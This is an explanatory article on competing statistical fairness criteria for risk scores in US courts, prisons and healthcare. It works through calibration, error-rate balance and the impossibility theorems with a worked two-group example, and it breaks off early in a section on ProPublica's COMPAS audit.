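# Competing definitions of fairness in algorithmic decisions in criminal justice and healthcare

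## The decisions, the scores and the main fairness criteria

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether decisions based on statistical predictions treat people fairly, especially people of different races or sexes. It draws on statistics, computer science, law and philosophy. Many of its hardest cases come from courts and hospitals because both use *risk scores*, which are numbers that rank people by the predicted chance or amount of some outcome, such as a new arrest, an illness or a medical bill. A judge may look at a score before deciding whether to release or jail someone, and a clinic may use one to choose which patients get extra attention.

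Most of the disagreement is about which test a score should pass. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* traces much of the literature to a 2016 dispute over COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use in bail, sentencing and parole decisions. Critics and defenders of COMPAS relied on different statistical measures of fairness. Later that year, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) that no score can satisfy the leading measures together except in special cases. An institution therefore has to choose among them, and the choice depends on what each one requires.

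### Decisions in courts, prisons and hospitals

After an arrest, a judge decides whether the accused person waits for trial in jail or at home, perhaps under conditions. Many US judges see the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) before deciding. Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah have introduced it statewide, according to *About the Public Safety Assessment* by Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research (APPR), which helps courts adopt the tool. The PSA uses nine factors, covering age, the current charge, criminal history and past court appearances, to estimate the chance that a released person will miss a court date, face a new arrest, or face a new arrest for a violent crime.

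At sentencing, a risk score can affect the kind of punishment. Virginia was the first US state to write risk assessment into its sentencing guidelines for this purpose, according to *Assessing Risk*, a set of studies of Virginia judges. The state's sentencing commission wanted to divert a quarter of prison-bound nonviolent offenders into alternative programmes. *Using risk assessment to inform sentencing decisions for nonviolent offenders in Virginia* describes how the commission used a score to identify those with the lowest risk. Pennsylvania's statute, as published on FindLaw, lets a court use a risk instrument as an aid in sentencing and as a reason to order a fuller report on the defendant.

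Parole boards use scores to help decide which prisoners to release. In US federal prisons, a tool called PATTERN estimates each prisoner's risk of committing crime after release and sorts prisoners into four risk levels. The National Institute of Justice's *Predicting Recidivism* explains that Congress required such a system in the First Step Act of 2018, mainly so that prisons could direct programmes and services to prisoners.

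In healthcare, scores often help decide who gets a place in a programme that has too few. Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues (2018), in *Aequitas*, describe a score they built with an HIV clinic in a large US city to predict which patients would drop out of treatment. The clinic had about 1,600 patients in its records and could give extra support to roughly 10% of them. In diagnosis, a doctor reads a test result as a probability of disease and decides whether to treat. Transplant systems also rank patients by score. For livers, a formula based on blood tests estimates the risk of death within about three months, and the sickest patients generally get the first offers. For kidneys, a formula that estimates kidney function helps determine when a patient can start building up time on the waiting list.

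### How a score becomes a decision

Each of these systems starts with a *target variable*, the recorded outcome that the score predicts, which is often a proxy. A court cares about crime but has records of arrests, and a group that police arrest more readily for the same conduct will appear to commit more crime. *Algorithmic Fairness*, a survey of the field's definitions by Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2021), adds that a single target can leave out much of what a careful decision-maker would weigh. A judge, for example, might consider how detention would affect a defendant's children.

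Next, the designers find which facts about past people were correlated with the outcome and combine them in a formula. The PSA's formula is simple enough to work by hand. For the missed-court scale, APPR's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) gives one point for a prior conviction, two for a single failure to appear in the past two years, four for two or more in that period, and one for an older failure. Someone with a prior conviction, one recent failure to appear and no other factors that add points has three points, which the tool converts to a 4 on a scale from 1 to 6.

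A risk score has meaning only through the outcomes of people who received it. In *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment*, Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg (2025) studied 10,872 felony cases in New Mexico and found that 90% of defendants with the lowest missed-court score came to court, compared with 48.5% of those with the highest. They had to exclude defendants who stayed in jail until their case ended, because those defendants could not miss a court date. The data that designers use to build pretrial scores have the same gap. Nobody can observe how detained people would have behaved if released, and the people judges released may differ from detained people with the same score.

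An institution turns scores into decisions with a *threshold*, the value above which it flags a person for detention, extra care or some other action. Either policy or capacity can determine the threshold. For example, a clinic with 160 places takes the 160 patients with the highest scores. The PSA produces scores but no recommendations. Each local court system writes a matrix that links scores to suggested conditions of release, and the judge makes the final decision. Those decisions don't always follow the scores. In Fulton County, APPR reports, nearly 40% of detained people had missed-court scores of 1 or 2, while about 10% of released people had scores of 5 or 6. Fairness results for the scores may therefore not hold for the decisions, or vice versa.

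### Criteria that compare groups

Suppose each person in two groups of 1,000 receives a score of 0.6 or 0.2, and the institution flags everyone who scores 0.6. The outcomes are as follows.

| | Flagged (0.6) | Not flagged (0.2) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, with the outcome | 300 | 100 | 400 |
| Group A, without it | 200 | 400 | 600 |
| Group B, with the outcome | 150 | 150 | 300 |
| Group B, without it | 100 | 600 | 700 |

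The *base rate*, the share of a group that has the outcome, is 40% in group A and 30% in group B. In the formulas below, Y = 1 means that a person has the outcome, S is the score, D = 1 means that the institution flags the person, and G is the group. The condition follows the bar, so P(Y = 1 | D = 1) is the share of flagged people who have the outcome.

**Calibration within groups** holds when people with the same score have the outcome equally often, whichever group they belong to. For every score s:

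P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = B)

The example meets this criterion. Among people with a score of 0.6, 300 of 500 in group A and 150 of 250 in group B have the outcome, which is 60% in both groups. At a score of 0.2, the share is 20% in both. Kleinberg and colleagues use a stronger version, which also requires the share to equal the score, and the example meets that too. A score that was 0.1 too high for everybody would meet the weaker version but not the stronger one.

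**Predictive parity** concerns the flagged people as a whole. It holds when the share of them who have the outcome is the same in every group:

P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = B)

Here, 60% of the flagged people in each group have the outcome. With only two scores, calibration guarantees that this share is equal across groups, but with more scores it does not, as Chouldechova (2017) points out in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*. For example, flagged people might have calibrated scores of either 0.5 or 0.9. If half of one group's flagged members have a 0.9, 70% of its flagged members will have the outcome. If only a tenth of another group's flagged members have a 0.9, 54% will.

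**Equal error rates** reverse the condition. Instead of starting from the flag and looking at the outcome, one starts from the outcome and looks at the flag. The *false positive rate* is the share of people without the outcome who nevertheless get flagged, and the *false negative rate* is the share of people with the outcome whom the flag misses. Both must match:

P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = B)

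P(D = 0 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(D = 0 | Y = 1, G = B)

The example fails both requirements. The false positive rate is 200 of 600 in group A (33.3%) and 100 of 700 in group B (14.3%). The false negative rate is 100 of 400 in group A (25%) and 150 of 300 in group B (50%). Computer scientists call the requirement that both rates be equal across groups "equalized odds", a term from *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016). The paper also proposed a looser version, "equal opportunity", for cases where Y = 1 is the favourable outcome, such as repaying a loan. It requires only that people who have that outcome get the good decision equally often in each group. Kleinberg and colleagues work with scores instead of flags, so their version requires that people without the outcome have the same average score in each group, and that people with it do too. In the example,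 the averages for people without the outcome are 0.33 in group A and 0.26 in group B, and for people with it they are 0.5 and 0.4.

**Equal selection rates**, or "demographic parity", ignore the outcome altogether and require the institution to flag the same share of each group:

P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B)

The example flags 50% of group A and 25% of group B. Chouldechova sets this criterion aside because she finds it hard to justify for predictions of reoffending. Mitchell and colleagues give a reason to keep considering it, which is that the recorded outcome, Y, may be measured so poorly that any criterion using Y is flawed too.

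**Equal AUC** is about ranking and involves no threshold. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen person with the outcome scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it, counting a tie as half; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. If i and j are two random members of the same group, the quantity

P(S of i > S of j | i has the outcome, j does not)

must be the same in group A as in group B. In the example it comes to 0.71 for group A and 0.68 for group B. For comparison, Ferguson and colleagues' 2021 study of the PSA in Bernalillo County, which Severson and colleagues summarise, found an AUC of 0.64 for missed court dates and 0.57 for violent arrests. A cruder relative is equal accuracy, the share of decisions that turn out correct, which is 70% in group A and 75% in group B. Neither figure gives any hint that the flag misses half of the people in group B who have the outcome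 and only a quarter of those in group A.

Groups' figures in real data never match exactly, so anyone who applies these criteria must also set a tolerance. Saleiro and colleagues divide one group's figure by the other's and, in one setting, accept any ratio between 0.8 and 1.25. Under that rule, the example passes on AUC and accuracy but fails on selection rates and both error rates. Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025), in *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*, build the tolerance into the design by minimising a weighted count of errors while keeping the gap in false negative rates small. The weights make explicit how many needless detentions a court would accept to prevent one crime, a judgement that is implicit in any threshold.

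### Criteria that need more than counts

An auditor can check the criteria described so far using only each person's group, outcome, and score or flag. But even these data can be unavailable. Race and ethnicity were missing for 64.6% of the New Mexico sample, so Severson and colleagues could not compare racial groups. The remaining criteria depend on what else is in a person's record or on how its contents came about.

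**Leaving race out** means that the formula does not use the person's group. If X is everything else in the record, two people with the same X must have the same chance of a flag:

P(D = 1 | X = x, G = A) = P(D = 1 | X = x, G = B)

COMPAS meets this condition for race, but PATTERN does not meet it for sex, because its developers made the instrument gender-specific, as *Tailoring to a mandate* (2022) reports. The problem with the criterion, as Hardt and colleagues note, is that other facts in the record can encode the omitted attribute. In a segregated city, for example, one can often infer a person's race from their home address.

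**Treating similar individuals alike** is the proposal of Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*. It requires a measure of distance, d, between any two people for the task at hand, with 0 for people who are alike in every relevant way and 1 for people who have nothing relevant in common. The chances of a flag for two people x and x′ may then differ by no more than the distance between them:

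|P(D = 1 | x) − P(D = 1 | x′)| ≤ d(x, x′)

If two defendants are 0.05 apart, their chances of detention can differ by at most five percentage points. An ordinary threshold breaks this rule, because two nearly identical people on either side of it have chances of 0 and 1. Dwork and colleagues therefore allow some randomness in the decision, so that the chance of detention rises gradually with risk. They concede that deciding how to measure the distance between people is among the most challenging parts of their framework, and they suggest that a regulator or a civil rights organisation might propose a measure and keep it open to public argument. Their closest medical example was a cardiology project that looked for patients with similar heart scans, heart sounds and doctors' reports, but it did not yet supply the measure they needed.

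**Counterfactual fairness** holds when the result would not change if only the person's group did. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, write it for a person from group A with record x as

P(D(A) = 1 | X = x, G = A) = P(D(B) = 1 | X = x, G = A)

where D(B) is the decision that the same person would have received as a member of group B. This sounds like leaving race out, but the two can conflict. Leaving race out holds the rest of the record fixed. The counterfactual lets the record change too, wherever group membership helped to shape it. To compute it, an analyst needs a causal model, a set of equations for what causes what. The analyst infers the person's hidden background traits from the record, switches the group in the model, and then works out the record and the decision afresh.

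Kusner and colleagues illustrate the difference with car insurance. Suppose that aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents, and that members of one race also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that charges more for red cars and ignores race will overcharge that group. If the insurer includes race in the formula, it can discount the part of the preference unrelated to driving. In a simple linear model, this gives the same prices as if the insurer could observe aggression directly, so the formula that uses race is counterfactually fair and the one that ignores it is not.

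Their policing example is closer to the problem a court faces. Segregated housing ties race to neighbourhood, and heavier policing in some neighbourhoods produces more arrests there, so a prediction based on neighbourhood fails the criterion even when it forecasts arrests well. The reliability of this conclusion depends on the causal model, and the data alone cannot show which model is correct. Mitchell and colleagues also record a dispute about whether "what if this defendant had been white?" is a well-defined question. Some statisticians accept only counterfactuals that an experimenter could create, such as a different name on a job application.

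### When a flag is a burden and when it is a benefit

None of the formulas contains any information about what happens to a flagged person. The table of 2,000 people shows how much that matters.

If the flag means detention before trial and the outcome is an arrest if released, a false positive is a person who is jailed but would not have been arrested. Group A has the grievance here, because one in three of its members who would not have been arrested is jailed, compared with one in seven in group B.

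Now suppose the flag gives a patient a place in a care programme, and the outcome is a serious illness in the coming year. A false positive gives a healthy person some extra attention, which does little harm. The harmful error is a false negative, which leaves a patient to fall ill without the help. The programme misses one in four of the patients in group A who will fall ill, and one in two of those in group B. Group B now has the grievance, although the people, scores and threshold are the same.

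Saleiro and colleagues build this distinction into the guide to Aequitas, their software for auditing scores. They advise auditors to compare false positives when an intervention can hurt people and false negatives when it mainly helps them. The same kind of prediction can lead to either kind of intervention. In one of their projects, a US city predicted who would return to the criminal justice system within six months, much as a bail score might, and offered preventive help to the 150 people at highest risk. *Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) observes that forecasts of where crime will happen can likewise guide extra police patrols or changes to the built environment that make crime harder. Virginia's sentencing tool benefits people with *low* scores, so the people it wrongs are those who would not have reoffended but scored too high for an alternative to prison.

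Two rates measure how often decisions miss people who need help. The false negative rate is the share of people needing help who were turned away. The *false omission rate*, P(Y = 1 | D = 0), is the share of people turned away who needed help. In the example, the false omission rate is 20% in both groups, so an auditor who used it would pass a care programme that misses half of group B's future patients.

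The city project shows why an auditor might still use the false omission rate. About 4.4% of some 400,000 people, or roughly 17,600, would have returned to the system, and even a flawless list of 150 would have missed more than 99% of them. Saleiro and colleagues judged comparing false negative rates inappropriate there and relied on false omission rates. At the HIV clinic, where about a tenth of appointments had no follow-up and the clinic could help about a tenth of patients, they considered both rates.

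The less harmful error also does harm, though often to someone else. When a court releases a person who goes on to commit a crime, the victim is harmed. Chouldechova cites estimates that put the cost of this error at between 2.6 and more than 15 times that of a false positive. In a care programme with a fixed number of places, giving a place to someone who would have stayed well denies it to a sicker patient. *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* (2026) studies this situation and warns that gaps in information between populations can make the allocation very unbalanced. If a hospital has limited records on one group, that group's scores will tend to bunch around its average, and few of its members will reach a high threshold, even if many of them are about to fall ill.

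## Mathematical proofs that the criteria conflict

The two-group table met calibration and predictive parity, but its error rates differed sharply between the groups because the base rate was 40% in group A and 30% in group B. When base rates differ, meeting some of the criteria means failing others, and proving this requires little more than counting the people in the table.

### Predictive parity and equal error rates

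Take one group of N people with base rate p. Call the share of flagged people who have the outcome PPV, for "positive predictive value", and shorten the false positive and false negative rates to FPR and FNR. The group contains pN people with the outcome, and the flag catches all of them except a share FNR:

flagged, with the outcome = (1 − FNR) × pN

The PPV then determines how many other people the flag catches. At a PPV of 60%, every 60 flagged people with the outcome come with 40 who do not have it, a ratio of 40/60. In general the ratio is (1 − PPV)/PPV, so

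flagged, without the outcome = [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR) × pN

To get the FPR, divide this number by everyone in the group without the outcome, (1 − p)N. The N cancels, leaving the identity that Chouldechova published in 2017:

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

In group A this gives 0.4/0.6 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.75 = 33.3%, and in group B 0.3/0.7 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.5 = 14.3%. Both match the counts in the table.

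A group's false positive rate (FPR) depends on the proportion of the group with the outcome (p), the positive predictive value (PPV) and the false negative rate (FNR): FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR). Suppose p is 40% in group A and 30% in group B, and a designer wants a PPV of 60% and an FNR of 25% in both groups. The FPR then has to be 33.3% in group A and 21.4% in group B. Whenever the groups have equal PPV and equal FNR, the ratio of their false positive rates equals the ratio of their odds of the outcome, p/(1 − p), which here is 1.56. In Chouldechova's COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so the ratio would be 1.63. Moving the threshold does not remove the conflict, because the formula holds at every threshold.

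The conflict disappears if the groups have equal base rates. It also disappears if the PPV is 100% in both groups, because the FPR is then zero in both whatever their base rates, and the FNRs can be equal too. A flag applied only to people who are certain to be cases can therefore pass all these tests while missing many others. Missed cases will then make up a larger share of unflagged people in the group with the higher base rate. A calibrated score must also match the actual rates among those people, so the theorem for scores has a narrower exception.

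### Calibration and equal average scores

Kleinberg and colleagues consider three conditions: the stronger form of calibration, equal average scores in both groups for people without the outcome, and equal average scores in both groups for people with it. They prove that a score can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction.

The proof starts by adding up scores. Among 100 people who score 0.6, calibration means that 60 have the outcome, and their 100 scores also add up to 60. The same is true at every score, so a group's scores must sum to the number of its members who have the outcome. Group A's scores do sum to 400, and group B's to 300. Now let x be the average score of people without the outcome and y the average of people with it. The same sum equals (1 − p)N × x + pN × y. Setting it equal to pN and dividing by N gives

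(1 − p)x + py = p, or x = [p/(1 − p)] × (1 − y)

For each group this is a straight line, and every calibrated score puts the group somewhere on its line. Group A is at x = 0.333, y = 0.5, and group B is at x = 0.257, y = 0.4. Equal averages would require both groups to be at the same point, but lines with different values of p have different slopes and cross only at x = 0, y = 1. At that point everyone without the outcome scores 0 and everyone with it scores 1, which is perfect prediction. The pretrial scores described earlier, with AUCs around 0.6, are far from perfect.

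If the base rates are equal, the two lines coincide, and the groups can share any point on them. A score that gives everybody the base rate is always calibrated and balanced, but it is useless because it does not distinguish between people. A more informative score may not exist. If people with identical records must get identical scores, finding out whether one exists is NP-complete, which means no known method stays fast on large problems. Unless the most accurate score already has equal averages, meeting all three conditions requires a less accurate one.

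The argument applies to any method of producing the score, including a points scale, a neural network and a judge's own estimate of the odds, whether or not the method uses race. It applies equally to medical outcomes. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a test for carriers of a disease that is more common in women than in men. Either the test's probabilities are skewed for at least one sex, or healthy people of one sex get higher average scores than healthy people of the other, or carriers of one sex get higher average scores than carriers of the other.

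The theorem does not show which condition to drop, and Kleinberg and colleagues say they do not mean to recommend one. The proof uses only base rates and average scores. To choose, an institution would need to know how much a wrongful detention or a missed diagnosis harms the person who suffers it, and whether avoiding that harm matters more than having a score that means the same thing for everybody.

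### A total that accuracy determines

The theorem rules out perfect fairness on all three conditions but does not tell a designer how far from it a given score must be. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, supply the missing quantity. They assume only that the score is calibrated overall, with both groups pooled. Within each group it may still be off. For any such score,

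weighted miscalibration + weighted error imbalance = mean squared error × difference in group share

Miscalibration is the difference between the groups in the share of people with a given score who have the outcome. Error imbalance is the difference between the groups in the average score of people with the same outcome. The mean squared error is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 or 0. The difference in group share is group A's share of the people with the outcome minus its share of the people without it.

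In the two-group table, a person who scores 0.6 contributes 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 to the squared error on average, and a person who scores 0.2 contributes 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. With 750 and 1,250 people at those scores, the mean squared error is 0.19. Group A contains 400 of the 700 people with the outcome (57.1%) and 600 of the 1,300 without it (46.2%), a difference of 0.1099. The right-hand side is therefore 0.19 × 0.1099 = 0.0209.

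The left-hand side comes to the same number. The weight for each error imbalance is the share of the population it applies to, multiplied by both groups' shares of those people. For people without the outcome, the weight is 0.65 × 0.462 × 0.538.

| | Gap, A minus B | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, people without the outcome | 0.0762 | 0.1615 | 0.0123 |
| Average score, people with the outcome | 0.1000 | 0.0857 | 0.0086 |
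| Share with the outcome, people with the same score | 0 | – | 0 |
| Total | | | 0.0209 |

The formal proof splits a covariance in two different ways, but the table shows why the identity holds. The groups' average scores are 0.4 and 0.3, a gap of 0.1, as calibration requires. Part of that gap exists because the outcome is ten percentage points more common in group A. Across both groups, people with the outcome average 0.457 and people without it average 0.292, so this difference would raise group A's average by 0.1 × (0.457 − 0.292), or about 0.0165. The remaining 0.0835 can only come from people in group A scoring higher than people in group B who had the same outcome.

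As a score becomes more accurate, those two averages, 0.457 and 0.292, move further apart. The difference in outcomes then explains more of the gap between the groups, and less remains as unfairness. With perfect prediction, the averages are 1 and 0 and no unfairness remains. This is one of the two exceptions in Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem. The other is equal base rates, which make the difference in group share zero.

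If a designer changes the score without changing its mean squared error, the total stays the same, so any reduction in one component must increase another. A change that reduces accuracy increases the total. Suppose the designer gives all 2,000 people a score of 0.35, the overall base rate. Error imbalance disappears because everyone has the same score, but the mean squared error rises to 0.2275 and the total to 0.0250, a fifth more than before. The total now consists entirely of miscalibration, because a score of 0.35 corresponds to a 40% chance in group A and a 30% chance in group B. Elzayn and Goldin saw the same pattern when they applied standard fairness software to the COMPAS data. Methods that reduced one kind of unfairness tended to increase another, and the total grew.

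But the total is a poor measure of harm. It is a net figure, so a large gap that disadvantages group A at one point can cancel a large gap that disadvantages group B at another, leaving a total near zero. A better score can also have a smaller total but a larger gap in one component. And the weights are small wherever one group is scarce, so if a minority makes up 2% of patients, even a large gap in its scores will barely change the total. Elzayn and Goldin present the identity as a description of what is possible, and it does not make any particular division of the total acceptable.

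### Equalising only one kind of error

A court that most wants to avoid jailing people needlessly might keep calibration and equalise the average scores of people who would not reoffend across groups, while letting the average scores of people who would reoffend differ. Kleinberg and colleagues left open when this is possible. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) answered that question in *On Fairness and Calibration*, using the same two straight lines.

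Making a calibrated score more accurate takes better data, but a designer can make it less accurate and keep it calibrated by replacing the scores of randomly chosen group members with the group's base rate. The scores remain calibrated because people chosen at random have the outcome at the base rate. If no better score is available for the group with the worse predictions, the designer can worsen the other group's score in this way until the two groups match on the chosen error rate. Pleiss and colleagues prove that no other calibrated way of matching the groups on that rate produces fewer errors.

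In the two-group table, people with the outcome have an average score of 0.5 in group A and 0.4 in group B. To bring group A's average down to 0.4, the designer has to give everyone in the group a score of 0.4, which leaves the group with no useful predictions. This also widens the gap for people without the outcome from 0.076 to 0.143. Their averages were originally 0.333 in group A and 0.257 in group B, and the designer cannot equalise these instead. Group B's average would have to rise to 0.333, but it can reach only 0.3, its value when everyone in group B gets the base rate.

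Pleiss and colleagues ran into this second obstacle with COMPAS. To match the average score of Black defendants who did not reoffend, white defendants would have needed a score worse than one that gave all of them the same number. The method worked on a dataset of 906 adults with and without heart disease. The team gave missed cases three times the weight of false alarms and equalised the weighted error rate for middle-aged people and seniors. The two rates were already close, so little had to change, but the age groups still had different mixes of errors.

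If two different combinations of errors must be equalised, the original theorem applies again, and only a perfect score can meet the requirements. Pleiss and colleagues dislike their own solution even for one combination, because it helps nobody in the worse-served group and withholds information about some people at random, which would be hard to defend to a patient or a defendant. They recommend collecting better data on the group whose predictions are worse.

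### Longer lists of criteria

Dozens of fairness criteria exist, and *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that no finite list of criteria, however long, can settle whether a score is fair.

Their theorem concerns criteria that compare an average between two groups, such as the share of people flagged. Suppose everyone in one group has two prior convictions, while in the other group half have none and half have four. The groups have the same average number of convictions, but the share of people with any conviction is 100% in the first and 50% in the second. Adding this second criterion to the list does not solve the problem, because a finite list of averages cannot fully determine a distribution. As long as the groups' data differ in some way, they will differ on another criterion, even if the base rates are equal.

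This result is broad, but its moral force is limited because under it, any difference between the groups' records counts as a possible unfairness, including differences that nobody objects to and that have no effect on a decision. An institution with good reasons to care about four particular criteria can still check those four. Matsui Smola and Smola accept a version of this point and recommend choosing criteria deliberately for the people a model affects.

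Their treatment of the older theorems is more directly useful, because it covers every pair among three demands. One is that scores have the same distribution in both groups, which extends equal selection rates to every threshold. Another is that they have the same distribution among people with the same outcome, which does the same for equal error rates. The third is that a score means the same in both groups, which is calibration in its weaker form. When base rates differ:

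- Equal selection rates and equal error rates at every threshold are compatible only if the score carries no information about the outcome.
- Equal error rates at every threshold and calibration are compatible only if the score separates the outcomes perfectly.
- Equal selection rates at every threshold and calibration are never compatible. Calibrated scores average out to each group's base rate, so their averages cannot match.

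Matsui Smola and Smola also show that a calibrated score must come closer to perfect prediction as it satisfies more of the best-chosen criteria for equal error rates. If it satisfies m of them, its average distance from the true outcome is at most 1/(√(m + 1) × the gap in base rates). With a gap of ten percentage points, as in the table, this limit stays at or above 1, the largest distance possible, until the score satisfies 100 criteria. The limit therefore rules out very little when there are few criteria and the gap is modest.

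### Different criteria for scores and decisions

Kleinberg and colleagues apply all three conditions to the score. But a defendant may care more about whether they are flagged, and scores and flags can be held to different criteria. In *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, Reich and Vijaykumar (2020) require the scores to be calibrated and the flags they produce at a common threshold to have equal error rates across groups. Both requirements can often be met even when base rates differ.

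The scores in the two-group table can be changed so that they are calibrated and a threshold of 0.4 produces the same error rates in both groups. In group A, 375 of the 500 high scorers, chosen at random, keep their score of 0.6. The other 625 members of the group get 0.28, which is the share of them who have the outcome. In group B, the 250 high scorers and about 94 randomly chosen low scorers all get 0.49, because about 49% of these 344 people have the outcome. The rest of the group stays at 0.2. Each score now matches the share of its recipients who have the outcome. The threshold flags the 375 people in group A and the 344 in group B, so both groups have a false positive rate of 25% and a false negative rate of about 44%.

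The same flag selects 37.5% of group A and 34.4% of group B, so it nearly achieves equal selection rates too. When error rates are equal, the gap in selection rates equals the gap in base rates multiplied by the difference in flag rates between people with the outcome and people without it. Equal error rates and equal selection rates therefore barely conflict when the groups' base rates are close.

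The theorem about scores still holds. The average score of people without the outcome is now 0.36 in group A and 0.27 in group B, a wider gap than before, and the total in Elzayn and Goldin's identity has risen from 0.0209 to 0.0224. Predictive parity is also lost, since 60% of flagged people in group A have the outcome and only 49% in group B. Reich and Vijaykumar acknowledge that this is unavoidable when error rates are equal.

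In general, the method works if both groups can have the same pair of error rates, and those rates put each group's flagged people at or above the threshold and its unflagged people below it. In the example, any threshold above 0.28 and up to 0.49 works. Reich and Vijaykumar applied the method to COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, with a threshold of 0.54, and produced calibrated scores whose flags had equal error rates for Black and white defendants. Pleiss and colleagues had found that calibration was incompatible with equalizing even one error rate on COMPAS, but they measured errors by average scores instead of flags.

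One practical drawback is that the designer has to know the threshold in advance, or at least a narrow range for it, because a judge who used a different threshold would get unequal errors again. Another is that some people's scores change at random, as they do in Pleiss and colleagues' method. Better data make the problem easier by enlarging the set of error rates that both groups can reach, while withholding informative facts from the formula makes it harder.

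### Approximate equality

In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) point out that a gap of 2, 5 or even 10 percentage points in false positive rates may be acceptable, depending on the use. They looked for combinations of false positive rate, false negative rate and PPV that keep every gap within such a tolerance, and then for models that do so on five real datasets. Even when base rates differed moderately, they found many models that came close to equality on all three measures. An institution that cares about accuracy instead of PPV can use a formula based on the two base rates and the tolerances to work out which error rates are possible before building a model. For PPV, the researchers had to map the possibilities by computer.

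A small change to the two-group table shows how this can happen. If only a random 300 of the 500 high scorers in group A are flagged, and group B is left unchanged, PPV remains 60% in both groups. The gap in false negative rates shrinks from 25 points to 5 (55% in group A and 50% in group B), and the gap in false positive rates shrinks from 19 points to just under 6 (20% in group A and 14.3% in group B). However, the flag misses another 120 people in group A who have the outcome, and people with the same score are treated differently at random.

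Whether this counts as near-equality depends on the measure. A false positive rate of 20% is 1.4 times a rate of 14.3%, which would fail the limit of 1.25 that Saleiro and colleagues used in one setting. Differences between rates also shrink automatically when an institution flags fewer people. Suppose a flag has a PPV of 60% and catches a tenth of the people with the outcome in each group. By Chouldechova's identity, the false positive rates are 4.4% and 2.9%, less than two points apart, but their ratio is still 1.56. This arithmetic probably explains part of why Bell and colleagues found in their experiments that more models qualified when there were fewer places to give out. Than (2026) argues in *No-Free-Fairness* for measuring disparities by ratios because a fixed difference can hide a disproportionate burden when the rates are low.

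Kleinberg and colleagues had already proved an approximate version of their theorem, in which nearly meeting all three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. This does not contradict Bell and colleagues, because "nearly" allows a wide margin. If the conditions hold to within 1%, the theorem's formula requires only that the base rates be within about 10.5 percentage points of each other, or that people with the outcome have an average score of at least 0.895. The base rates in the two-group table differ by ten points, so they would satisfy this requirement.

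For scores, Elzayn and Goldin's identity gives a tighter constraint. If the table's scores keep their accuracy and remain calibrated within groups, the weighted total of the two gaps in average score must still be 0.0209. If the gaps are equal, each must be about 0.084. Bell and colleagues' results therefore help mainly institutions that can adjust whom they flag and accept gaps of several points. A court committed to a calibrated score of modest accuracy has much less room to narrow the gaps.

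### Outcomes with more than two values

All these proofs assume that a person either has the outcome or doesn't. Many targets are quantities, such as a patient's medical costs or days in hospital, and for those the conflict can disappear. Elzayn and Goldin construct an example that can be illustrated with costs. Suppose patients' yearly costs are spread evenly on a scale from 0 to 1, and a score predicts 0.75 for everyone in the upper half and 0.25 for everyone in the lower half. One group makes up 90% of the upper half and 10% of the lower half, but within each half, group membership is unrelated to cost.

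The groups' average costs differ widely, at 0.7 and 0.3, and the score is far from perfect, since it gives the same score to a patient who costs 0.55 and one who costs 0.95. Yet it is calibrated within groups, because patients with a score of 0.75 cost 0.75 on average in both groups. It is also balanced, because any two patients with the same cost get the same score.

This works only while the outcome remains a quantity. If the hospital defines a high-cost patient as one above 0.75, the base rates are 45% in one group and 5% in the other. The average scores among patients who are *not* high-cost are then 0.66 and 0.28, so the criteria conflict again. Elzayn and Goldin prove that the impossibility also holds for quantities if two conditions are met: one group's share of people rises or falls steadily with the outcome, and the average predictions for two levels of the outcome are never further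 apart than the levels themselves. Their example does not meet the second condition, because patients just above and just below the middle have almost the same costs but predictions of 0.75 and 0.25. Whether a real model meets the second condition depends on how its designers built it.

When an algorithm predicts a quantity such as cost, a more accurate prediction can also increase the total unfairness if the improvement comes mostly at cost levels where one group is rare. Fairness criteria can also conflict when they measure benefits instead of prediction errors. *Trade-offs between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation* (2022) proves that criteria comparing how much each group gains from scarce resources conflict when each criterion puts people's gains on a different scale.

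## Audits of risk scores in courts and prisons

An auditor who checks a risk score for calibration and one who checks its error rates can reach opposite conclusions without either making a mistake, as happened in the 2016 dispute over COMPAS. The US government's reviews of PATTERN, the federal prison tool, are closer to the calibration side, and they have found that PATTERN fails the test its reviewers prefer.

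### ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS

*Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), an investigation for the news organisation ProPublica, began with two arrests in the Fort Lauderdale area of Florida. Brisha Borden, a Black 18-year-old who had picked up a child's bicycle and scooter and then dropped them, got a COMPAS risk score of 8 out of 10. Vernon Prater, a white 41-year-old who had shoplifted tools and had already served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery, got a 3. Two years later Borden had no new charges, and Prater was in prison for breaking into a warehouse. The investigation's case for bias rested on its data, since any imperfect score will produce pairs like this one, including some with the races reversed, and the pair therefore proves little.

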